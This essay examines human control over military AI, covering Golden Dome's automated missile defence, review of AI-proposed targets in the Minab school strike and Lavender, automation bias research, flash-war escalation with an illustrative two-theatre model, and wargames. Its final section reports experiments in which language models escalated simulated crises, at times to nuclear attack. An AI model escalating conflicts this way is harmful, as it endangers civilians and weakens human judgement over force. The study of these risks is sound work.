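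A satellite would detect the heat of a launch, and other sensors would track the missile as it climbed. Software would combine their reports into one track, separate warheads from decoys and debris, and decide which interceptor should take which missile. That last step is the weapon-target assignment problem on a very large scale. Orbiting interceptors make it harder, because one can catch a missile in its boost phase only if its orbit has brought it close enough while the missile's engines are still burning.

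As an illustration, if a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, the sensors need 45 to establish a track and the interceptor needs 110 to reach the missile, then 25 seconds are left for a decision. Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that an attack with hundreds of launches would leave no time for a person to decide on each shot. But an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and interceptors that meet it in space after its engines stop have many more minutes. A person could approve a plan for those interceptors even if the ones in orbit had to fire automatically.

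Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, has called for an automated network that detects threats and responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. That speed is a sensible aim for passing data between sensors, but it matters little when deciding whether to launch an interceptor that then flies for ten minutes.

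General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, calls the planned shield "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). In September 2026, he gave the clearest public account of human authority in it, saying that it can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with increasing automation as the threat accelerates.

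Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, point out that this leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which engagements the system would then take on or refuse. An enemy might also learn what triggers the change. They want officials to write and rehearse these rules before the first interceptor enters service, and complain that contracts so far have paid for interceptors, satellites and launches, but not for the rules that connect them. Their model is Israel's civil defence, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds without anyone's approval. The comparison supports writing rules in advance, but a false launch can destroy an aircraft, which is far more serious than sending people to shelters for a while.

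A continental network would also track far more harmless objects than a single battery. American controllers handle roughly 45,000 flights a day. If software wrongly classified one flight in a million as a cruise missile, it would make this mistake about every 22 days. People could correct these errors in peacetime, when they approve each shot. In a war, most airliners would be grounded, but military traffic would increase and the automatic mode might be on. A single false track on the shared network could also lead several sites to fire.

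Most of this is still a plan. Guetlein expects a first stage by 2028 and the full system by 2035. The first stage is meant to defend against an attack by a "rogue nation" or an attempt to destroy the country's leadership. Defense Daily suggests that it could consist largely of the existing interceptors in Alaska, with some Patriot and other batteries added. The Space Force intends to demonstrate interceptors in orbit in 2028 and has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies. The Pentagon puts the programme's cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but Guetlein says its estimate is for a different shield from the one he is building.

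Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that American forces overseas could eventually adopt the command software too. A rule that treats every ballistic missile approaching North America as hostile would rarely be wrong, but rules for the Gulf would have to account for American, Kuwaiti and Iranian aircraft that may all be flying at once.

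## Whether approving each strike amounts to control

Planned attacks on buildings and headquarters rarely have to be decided within seconds, as a ship's defensive fire does, so a military can have an officer approve each one. That officer is "in the loop" even if a program such as Maven suggested the target, and even if the officer clicks "approve" without looking.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs time, and how much depends on the target. An officer watching live drone video might confirm within a minute that a vehicle in open desert is a missile launcher. Checking a building in a town might take an hour, because someone has to find out who uses it now.

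The reviewer also needs information from a source other than the one behind the proposal. An officer who only rereads the database entry behind a target can catch a mistyped coordinate, but not an entry that is years out of date. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent. How much a separate check could add depends on how often both make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only 6.4 per cent of objects (0.4 × 0.16). If the same misleading pictures fooled both, that share could be as much as 16 per cent.

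Maven's success rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to the same figures, which may not apply to today's version. Reviewers who know this will be wary of a vehicle that the program found through cloud, but those who have seen only clear-weather demonstrations may trust the program too much.

Approving each strike gives an officer control only if the officer can refuse. In some headquarters, a junior officer might only be able to raise a question, which a superior can dismiss. Other officers may have the right to refuse but be discouraged from using it. If a commander wants 1,000 targets by morning, every refusal creates more work, because someone has to prepare a replacement. Officers may also get poor performance reports for reviewing slowly, but never hear about mistaken strikes they carelessly approved.

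A record of an approval normally contains a name and a time, and a detailed log might also show how long the officer had the file open. It doesn't show whether the officer had recent pictures, knew the program's weaknesses or felt free to say no.

### Eighty-six seconds or half an hour

The average time between strikes doesn't show how long people had to review each one, because several reviewers can work at once. The United States carried out roughly 1,000 strikes on the first day of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. If 20 reviewers had divided the targets among themselves and worked without a break, they would have had about 29 minutes for each target.

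Neither figure shows how well anyone checked the targets, because the number of reviewers isn't public. If the 20 people worked in two 12-hour shifts, the time would fall to 14.4 minutes per target. If three of them also had to approve each target separately, each reviewer would have 4.8 minutes per target.

If analysts had already checked a target before the war, the last reviewer might only have needed to find out whether anything had changed. The reviewer could do that in a few minutes with a new picture, but might learn nothing from studying an old one for half an hour.

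An average can also hide large differences in review time. Twenty people could spend two minutes on each of 900 targets and four and a half hours on each of the other 100, and the average would still be 28.8 minutes. To judge the quality of the reviews, outsiders would need to know the time spent on each target, the evidence available and the number of targets rejected. Even a rejection rate close to zero could mean either that the proposals were excellent or that the reviewers were careless.

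### How people treat a computer's advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, or to act on a false report. Few published experiments have tested serving targeting staff, so most of the evidence comes from students, pilots, police officers and members of the public.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the first kind of mistake in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task and gave some of them a computer aid that warned of events requiring a response. The aid missed a few events that were still visible on the instruments. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of these events, while students with it responded correctly to 59 per cent.

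Professionals make such mistakes too. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation's failures. They also shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although other instruments showed no fire. Flying experience did not make these errors less likely.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to choosing targets. More than 500 civilians briefly saw images, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. They had little information and no real lives were at stake, so trained staff with a full target file might do better.

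Knowing more about AI seems to help people judge how far to trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least background in AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The study compared different people, so it doesn't prove that training those with a little knowledge would correct their over-reliance.

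Training can reduce automation bias. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, J. Elin Bahner and colleagues let some of them see a decision aid fail during training. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always completely. But a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training cannot prevent it. Training may still be worthwhile if it weakens the bias.

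Friso Selten and colleagues tested 124 Dutch police officers in 2023 and found that they were more likely to follow an AI recommendation if it agreed with their own judgement. Explaining the recommendation made no clear difference. Officers' reliance on their own judgement is reassuring if that judgement is good. But if a military officer expects a building to be a barracks and a program classifies it as one, the agreement may discourage people from questioning either judgement.

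Rare mistakes are harder to find, even without a computer's advice. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. Wolfe's team later found a similar effect among newly trained American airport screeners.

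If target reviewers behaved the same way, a list of 1,000 targets with 100 errors would still have 16 after review, and one with ten errors would have three. Better software would leave fewer errors after review, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors it made.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more.

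The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American military's main targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 the school had its own entrances and was walled off from the base. A football pitch and brightly painted walls were visible in 2018. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that did not feed the main database.

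A New York Times report, cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, found that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture, since those images would date from about 2019. The age may be approximate, or the staff's images may have been less clear.

Reviewers who had only the database and old images could have spent an hour on the target and still approved it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that they would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images.

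They also had less time to finalise targets because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack. Civilian-protection teams, weakened by cuts, never reviewed the site. Three people told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, some staff had doubts about the data but lacked the power to make anyone act on them.

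#### How much AI contributed

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation also blamed overreliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

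Both accounts could be true. Maven could have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. A contract can make the government responsible for the data, but an officer at a screen may still not know who has checked it.

The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that available reporting does not establish that AI chose the school by itself. The false entry predated the war, and staff working from paper could have made the same mistake. AI may have contributed indirectly, by helping planners prepare so many targets that each received less attention. The public evidence doesn't show how much this mattered at Minab.

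#### What remains disputed

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that it might never be possible to say what had happened. The physical evidence points strongly to an American strike. ProPublica reports that the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk strike next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have these missiles. A preliminary military investigation had also concluded by March that the strike was American.

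Whether the attack was lawful is a separate question. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. The finding doesn't bind any court.

Most of what is known about the strike's causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished investigation. They said it had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The findings could show what each reviewer saw and whether anyone objected, which would help distinguish errors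 in the data from failures in the review.

### What witnesses told Congress

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from campaign groups, research institutes and a university, none of whom spoke for the Pentagon.

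Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person approving a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt a system.

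Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, was more concerned with the type of software than with how autonomous it was. He explained that a small change in the input can greatly change the output of a statistical system. An operator who has learned how ordinary software fails may therefore be unprepared for this system's failures, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a recommendation.

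Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should state whether AI was involved, which they don't currently have to do. A case described in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an article by a campaigner, shows why such records are needed. When asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

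Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He also warned against blaming AI for every problem. If commanders decide to accept a certain level of civilian harm, the software works within the limit they set.

The Pentagon's general answer to such criticism is that people remain in charge. Defense Secretary Hegseth told a Senate committee earlier in the year, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to a CNN article carried by ABC 17 News. Admiral Cooper of Central Command has likewise said that people decide what to strike and when. These statements answer the claim that AI gives the final order, but not Mysyshyn's question of whether the people who give it can recognise a bad recommendation in time.

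Pentagon policy also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but people need staff and records to exercise that judgment. In May the department's inspector general found that the Pentagon had lost or reassigned civilian-protection personnel and stopped funding a system for managing data on civilian harm. A senior committee that was supposed to oversee the work had stopped meeting. This is stronger evidence of a weakness in review than the witnesses' general warnings, because it concerns the offices meant to catch such mistakes.

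### Lavender

The most detailed claims about hurried approval concern Lavender, an Israeli military program. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published "Lavender" in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the program had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. It did so by comparing information about people with the characteristics of known militants.

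Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of the program's results and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If the same rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, and the error rate may have varied, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people were attacked by mistake.

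The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that it does not produce a list of people the army may attack. It added that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The army's and the officers' accounts directly conflict on what the program does. They may conflict less on human review, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they said people did. A rule can require an independent examination even if a tired officer spends 20 seconds on it. The officers had direct knowledge, and several gave similar accounts, but they were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the army's records. Human Rights Watch (2026) has also documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza and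 notes that only some of them use AI.

Even if the 90 per cent figure is right, each name would still have needed individual review after the sample check. A commander would know from the check that roughly one name in ten is wrong, but not which ones. The reviewer has to find those names, and confirming that the person is a man would rarely identify them.

### What Stanislav Petrov's doubt added

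The best-known example of a person overruling a military computer dates from 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

He doubted the system because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and because the satellites were new and he did not fully trust them. Ground radar had not detected anything either, although newly launched missiles would have been beyond its range. He was still unsure, and later called the decision a 50-50 guess at best. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

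Petrov had only a few minutes, but he understood the equipment and could compare its warning with what he knew about nuclear strategy. He questioned why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A program that only counted launches would not have taken this into account, and a programmer could write a rule for it only after thinking of the question. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook properly during the alarm, which gave other officers little encouragement to follow his example.

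The hearing in September opened with a smaller case of the same kind. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He noticed panic on one man's face and told his soldiers not to shoot, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

Neither case shows how often human doubt prevents a disaster. People remember Petrov because he was right, while an officer who correctly trusted an alarm, or wrongly doubted one, is less likely to become famous. It is also uncertain what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, because he could not launch missiles himself and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the warning.

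To measure the value of reviewers' doubt, researchers would have to count both correct and mistaken refusals. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. If reviewers reject half the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the others, they prevent ten mistaken strikes and block 49 valid ones. That may be well worth it if a mistake would kill children and the valid targets can wait a day. The same rate of refusal could be disastrous in air defence, where people can die if a reviewer doubts a real attack.

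### Errors that software can catch

People made serious targeting mistakes long before Maven. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) describes an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in August 2021 that killed ten civilians. One of those killed in the 2021 strike was an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, according to Just Security.

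Analysts had followed that car around Kabul for about eight hours, so they had plenty of time. An Air Force review found that they had interpreted what they saw to fit their belief that the driver was a terrorist, and it recommended giving someone in the room the job of challenging such beliefs. More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look for evidence that the target is wrong.

Software could do some of this work well. A program can compare each target's newest satellite picture with older ones and flag a new wall or entrance, without the fatigue a human analyst would feel after hundreds of targets. It can also search separate databases for notes such as the one the analyst wrote about Minab. According to a source quoted by Hindustan Times, Palantir built tools after the strike that look for reasons to disqualify a target and for mistakes people may have missed.

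Such automated checks may be the only practical ones in a very large war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system designed for fighting insurgents probably wouldn't suit a war with China, which would be far faster and larger. This is a good reason to automate routine checks, but it doesn't justify cutting the staff who investigate what the software flags.

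The software's role also matters. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) points out that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to others. Mistakes by a program that proposes targets have different effects from mistakes by one that looks for reasons to reject them. If the second program wrongly objects to striking a barracks, staff lose some time, but if it finds no reason to reject a school, they may approve the strike with more confidence than they would have had without the program.

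Airports test for that kind of misplaced confidence by sometimes inserting a false image of a weapon into an X-ray of a bag and recording whether the screener notices it. A headquarters could do the same in exercises by hiding a school or a friendly unit among hundreds of valid targets and counting how many reviewers find it, with and without the software's help.

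## How automated responses could escalate and spread between theatres

The response to a mistaken strike, such as the one at Minab, can kill many more people than the strike itself. If software helps prepare that response, and the response triggers another in a different region, the fighting could grow faster than either government intended. Links between theatres could encourage both vertical escalation, which makes a conflict more violent, and horizontal escalation, which spreads it to new places or parties.

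### The flash war argument

The idea of a "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by two American market regulators that September, an investment company had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of contracts tied to the price of leading shares. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly passed them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200. This trading looked like demand, so the investment company's program sold more. The Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes.

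Each program worked as its owner intended, but together they produced a result that no owner wanted. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* calls the high-frequency trading programs the main drivers of the crash, but the regulators gave more weight to the single large sale that started it. People made the fall worse by selling in alarm. The crash is therefore good evidence that interacting programs can amplify a shock, but weaker evidence that they can create one.

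Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who described Aegis's settings, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that a flash war would be "downright disastrous". In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he asked whether military systems could interact so fast that people would struggle to control the escalation.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) applies the Cold War idea of crisis instability to autonomous weapons. Weapons make a crisis unstable if they give a government strong reasons to attack quickly, before it has collected reliable information and weighed its options. Missiles with several warheads did this, because the side that fired first could destroy several enemy missiles with one of its own. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to make crises more unstable too. A drone that needs no radio link to an operator can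 react sooner, so a military that keeps its operators may fear losing to one that doesn't.

Suppose two countries' armed drones patrol near each other during a crisis. One drone's software mistakes a sudden turn for an attack and fires. The other side's drones follow a rule to return fire, and within a minute both fleets are fighting, although neither government ordered it. Each military may have tested its software thoroughly, but only against a guess at the other's, because both keep their software secret.

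Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) explains why such a failure could be large. People tend to make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one program can make the same mistake at once. The damage also spreads faster in a "tightly coupled" system, where each part affects the next so quickly that people have no time to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several automatic safeguards acted within 13 seconds of the first fault. Operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. In a war, an opponent would also be trying to cause such confusion.

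### Where the comparison with a market fails

Physical limits make a war slower than a market crash. Missiles take time to reach their targets and can be fired only once, while a trading program can sell a contract and buy it back a moment later.

Other differences make war more dangerous. Share prices regained most of their sudden loss within about 20 minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. A strike that has killed people cannot be undone, and the country that was hit may want revenge long after the software has stopped. A stock exchange can also halt trading for everyone, but two countries at war have no comparable authority above them.

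The traders had authorized their programs to trade, but no military has publicly authorized software to attack in a second theatre. A flash war in the near future would therefore probably involve software that advises people as well as software that fires automatically. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China in which neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. Their story is fiction and doesn't prove that this would happen, but it describes a danger that a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove.

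In an example from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, software warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land where Poland meets Lithuania, and proposes several responses. A commander with only minutes to decide cannot check the warning and may simply accept the software's recommendation. If engineers built the software to maximise the chance of winning the battle, it might recommend a strike that wins the battle but starts a wider war.

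### A model of two linked theatres

Automated responses can escalate even when they are slow. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until one seller was asking more than $23 million. The programs changed the prices only about once a day, so either seller could easily have stopped them, but neither was checking.

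Similar arithmetic can describe fighting in two theatres. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. In each round, the force that both sides use in a theatre is 0.8 of that theatre's last level plus 0.3 of the other theatre's last level:

next A = 0.8 × A + 0.3 × B

next B = 0.8 × B + 0.3 × A

The 0.8 means fighting in one theatre would die down by itself, perhaps because each exchange destroys some weapons. The 0.3 represents everything that fighting in one theatre causes in the other, such as retaliation against a distant base. Suppose fighting breaks out in A at a level of 10 while B is quiet.

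| Round | A, linked | B, linked | Total, linked | A without the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 25.9 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 108.3 | 0.04 |

Without the link, the fighting in A has almost stopped after 25 rounds. With it, the total across both theatres grows by 10 per cent a round from the start, and by then is more than ten times its original level. The fighting in A still declines for the first few rounds while B's grows, so an observer who watched only A might be reassured at first and miss the rise in the total.

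If each round takes two seconds, the 25 rounds take 50 seconds. If people examine each response and a round takes 30 minutes, the same exchange takes 12.5 hours. The growth per round is the same in both cases, but the slower pace gives governments half a day to notice and change course. Fifty seconds is less time than a commander would need to read a report.

In the model, governments could stop the spiral by weakening the link in only one direction. If fighting in A still adds 0.3 to B, but fighting in B adds only 0.1 to A, the total rises by about 17 per cent and then slowly dies down. Adding a third theatre can turn decline into growth. When two theatres affect each other at 0.15, the total eventually shrinks by 5 per cent a round, but when three all affect one another at 0.15, it grows by 10 per cent a round.

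Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, used similar equations in the 1930s to describe arms races. Both his equations and this model use fixed numbers for how strongly each side reacts, which is a weakness because leaders can ignore a provocation or suddenly answer a small attack with a huge one. Nobody has measured how strongly fighting in one real theatre drives fighting in another.

### How fighting could cross from one theatre to another

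Different theatres can depend on the same satellites. American satellites that detect the heat of missile launches serve regional missile defences and also warn of nuclear attack. An opponent might blind one to protect its launchers in the Middle East, but this would also weaken the warning for other regions that the satellite watches. Commanders in those regions might put their forces on alert because they could no longer tell whether an attack was coming.

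Shared data can spread a mistake between theatres. Suppose five headquarters each have a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless object for a missile. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong in one in ten billion cases. If they all rely on the same track from the same software, all five will be wrong in one in 100.

Retaliation can spread a conflict to countries that host foreign forces. In June 2025, American bombers flew from Missouri to attack Iranian nuclear sites. Iran responded the next day by firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American base in Qatar. It had given advance notice, nobody died, and a ceasefire followed within about a day. The governments used the time between the two attacks to exchange messages. If Iran had used software that automatically fired at the nearest American base within minutes, the governments would not have had time to do this.

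Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study how smaller wars could draw in great powers through alliances and local forces they support. They model the risk of a great-power war by multiplying the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that attempts to calm the crisis fail. They give no numbers for these chances, but if the success rate of attempts to calm a crisis fell from 95 to 90 per cent, for example, the failure rate would double, and so would the risk of a great-power war. They think AI could cause such a fall by shortening the time for decisions and making false information more common, but that better technology for managing crises could limit the effect.

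An alert meant to deter an attack can look like preparation for one. In October 1973, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops to the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. According to Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings, the alert puzzled Soviet leaders, and they decided not to respond. If Soviet forces had automatically matched every American alert, the leaders would not have had that choice.

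Escalation can also spread between theatres through shared missile stocks. CNN reported that the United States fired 100 to 150 of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude, while defending Israel in June 2025. This was about a quarter of its stock. A Pacific commander left short of interceptors might want to destroy enemy launchers early in a crisis, before they can fire more missiles than the remaining interceptors can stop. Software that sends interceptors wherever they are most immediately useful could create this pressure without any action by either side in the Pacific. An opponent might also attack because it sees that the defences are weak.

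#### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

The most dangerous link is nuclear entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, networks or bases. An attack on the conventional forces can accidentally damage the nuclear ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that the American strategy for joining sensors and weapons includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications. If one network carried both nuclear orders and data for conventional strikes, an opponent that attacked it to stop the strikes might appear to be preparing a nuclear attack. Integrating these systems does not mean that AI would decide to launch nuclear weapons.

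China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so American software that finds a launcher may not be able to tell which type of warhead it has. In 2017, Li Bin of Tsinghua University and Tong Zhao, then at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center in Beijing, warned that American attacks on China's conventional missiles or their command systems could also damage its nuclear forces, and that Beijing might then think the United States was trying to disarm it. They called the risks of this entanglement between conventional and nuclear forces "underappreciated" and said that Chinese experts, too, had paid them too little attention.

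Burgess Laird, an American analyst, found in a 2017 study that Chinese military writers treated escalation mainly as something a skilful commander could control, and said little about how it might happen by accident. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, was more worried. In a 2020 article with John Allen, who had co-written the prediction of "hyperwar", she argued that an attacker might be unable to limit the damage from AI-enabled weapons, and that this could escalate a conflict. These are individual opinions, and the Chinese military's plans are secret.

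AI could also make nuclear forces seem easier to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how software could combine reports from drones and undersea sensors to track mobile missile launchers and submarines. These weapons are meant to survive a first attack and strike back. A government that expected to lose them might adopt "launch on warning", firing before the enemy's missiles land, or let local commanders decide when to fire.

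Software that tracks missile launchers might contribute to escalation even if it worked badly. In his article *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability*, James Johnson argues that a state's beliefs about what AI can do may affect a crisis as much as AI's actual capabilities. A country could scatter its launchers because of an exaggerated report about an opponent's software, and the opponent could see the movement as preparation for an attack.

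The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were killed. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to other officers and send up rockets to broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. An attack that only cuts communications can be especially dangerous with such a system, because the silence could help set off a launch.

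### Wargames with human players

Researchers have no real crises between automated forces to study, so they have used war games. RAND, an American research institute, described an early one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented countries including the United States, China and Japan in a future where autonomous weapons were common. They could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons, and some increased it to show they were serious. The weapons' speed then led to escalation the players had not intended.

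The RAND game supports part of the flash war argument, but it was exploratory. RAND did not run the same crisis many times with faster and slower weapons, so it could not measure how much of the escalation was due to speed. The players' use of autonomy as a signal may be the more useful finding. A threat is easier to believe if the side making it has given up some of its ability to hold back, but that side is then less able to prevent an accident.

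CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled test from 2023. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years' experience in national security advised an invented country, Green State, in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had adopted AI. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of measure.

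CSIS treats this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the test was weak. With about 15 players in each group, the game would probably not have detected even a doubling in the share choosing a military response, from 30 to 60 per cent. The game also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. The organisers had decided the rival's moves beforehand, and no automated weapons reacted to one another, so the game could not have produced a flash war.

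Players who did not know the rival's capabilities used diplomacy more and wanted each side to understand the other's AI better. Those who knew them wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft and other sensors, but worried that the rival's automated warning system might mistake these for preparations to attack. They expected direct contact between governments to reduce this risk.

### Language models in simulated crises

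Researchers can run many more war games with language models than with people. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play out a 14-day crisis. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries, each choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training with human feedback, escalated the most. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

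In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of an earlier experiment to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They ran each version ten times and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down ways to calm the crisis before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

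Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's aggressiveness depends partly on how people use it. But the same model played all eight countries and received the same calming instructions for each. In a real crisis, a headquarters could give these instructions only to its own software, and an opponent might exploit that restraint. The study also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims.

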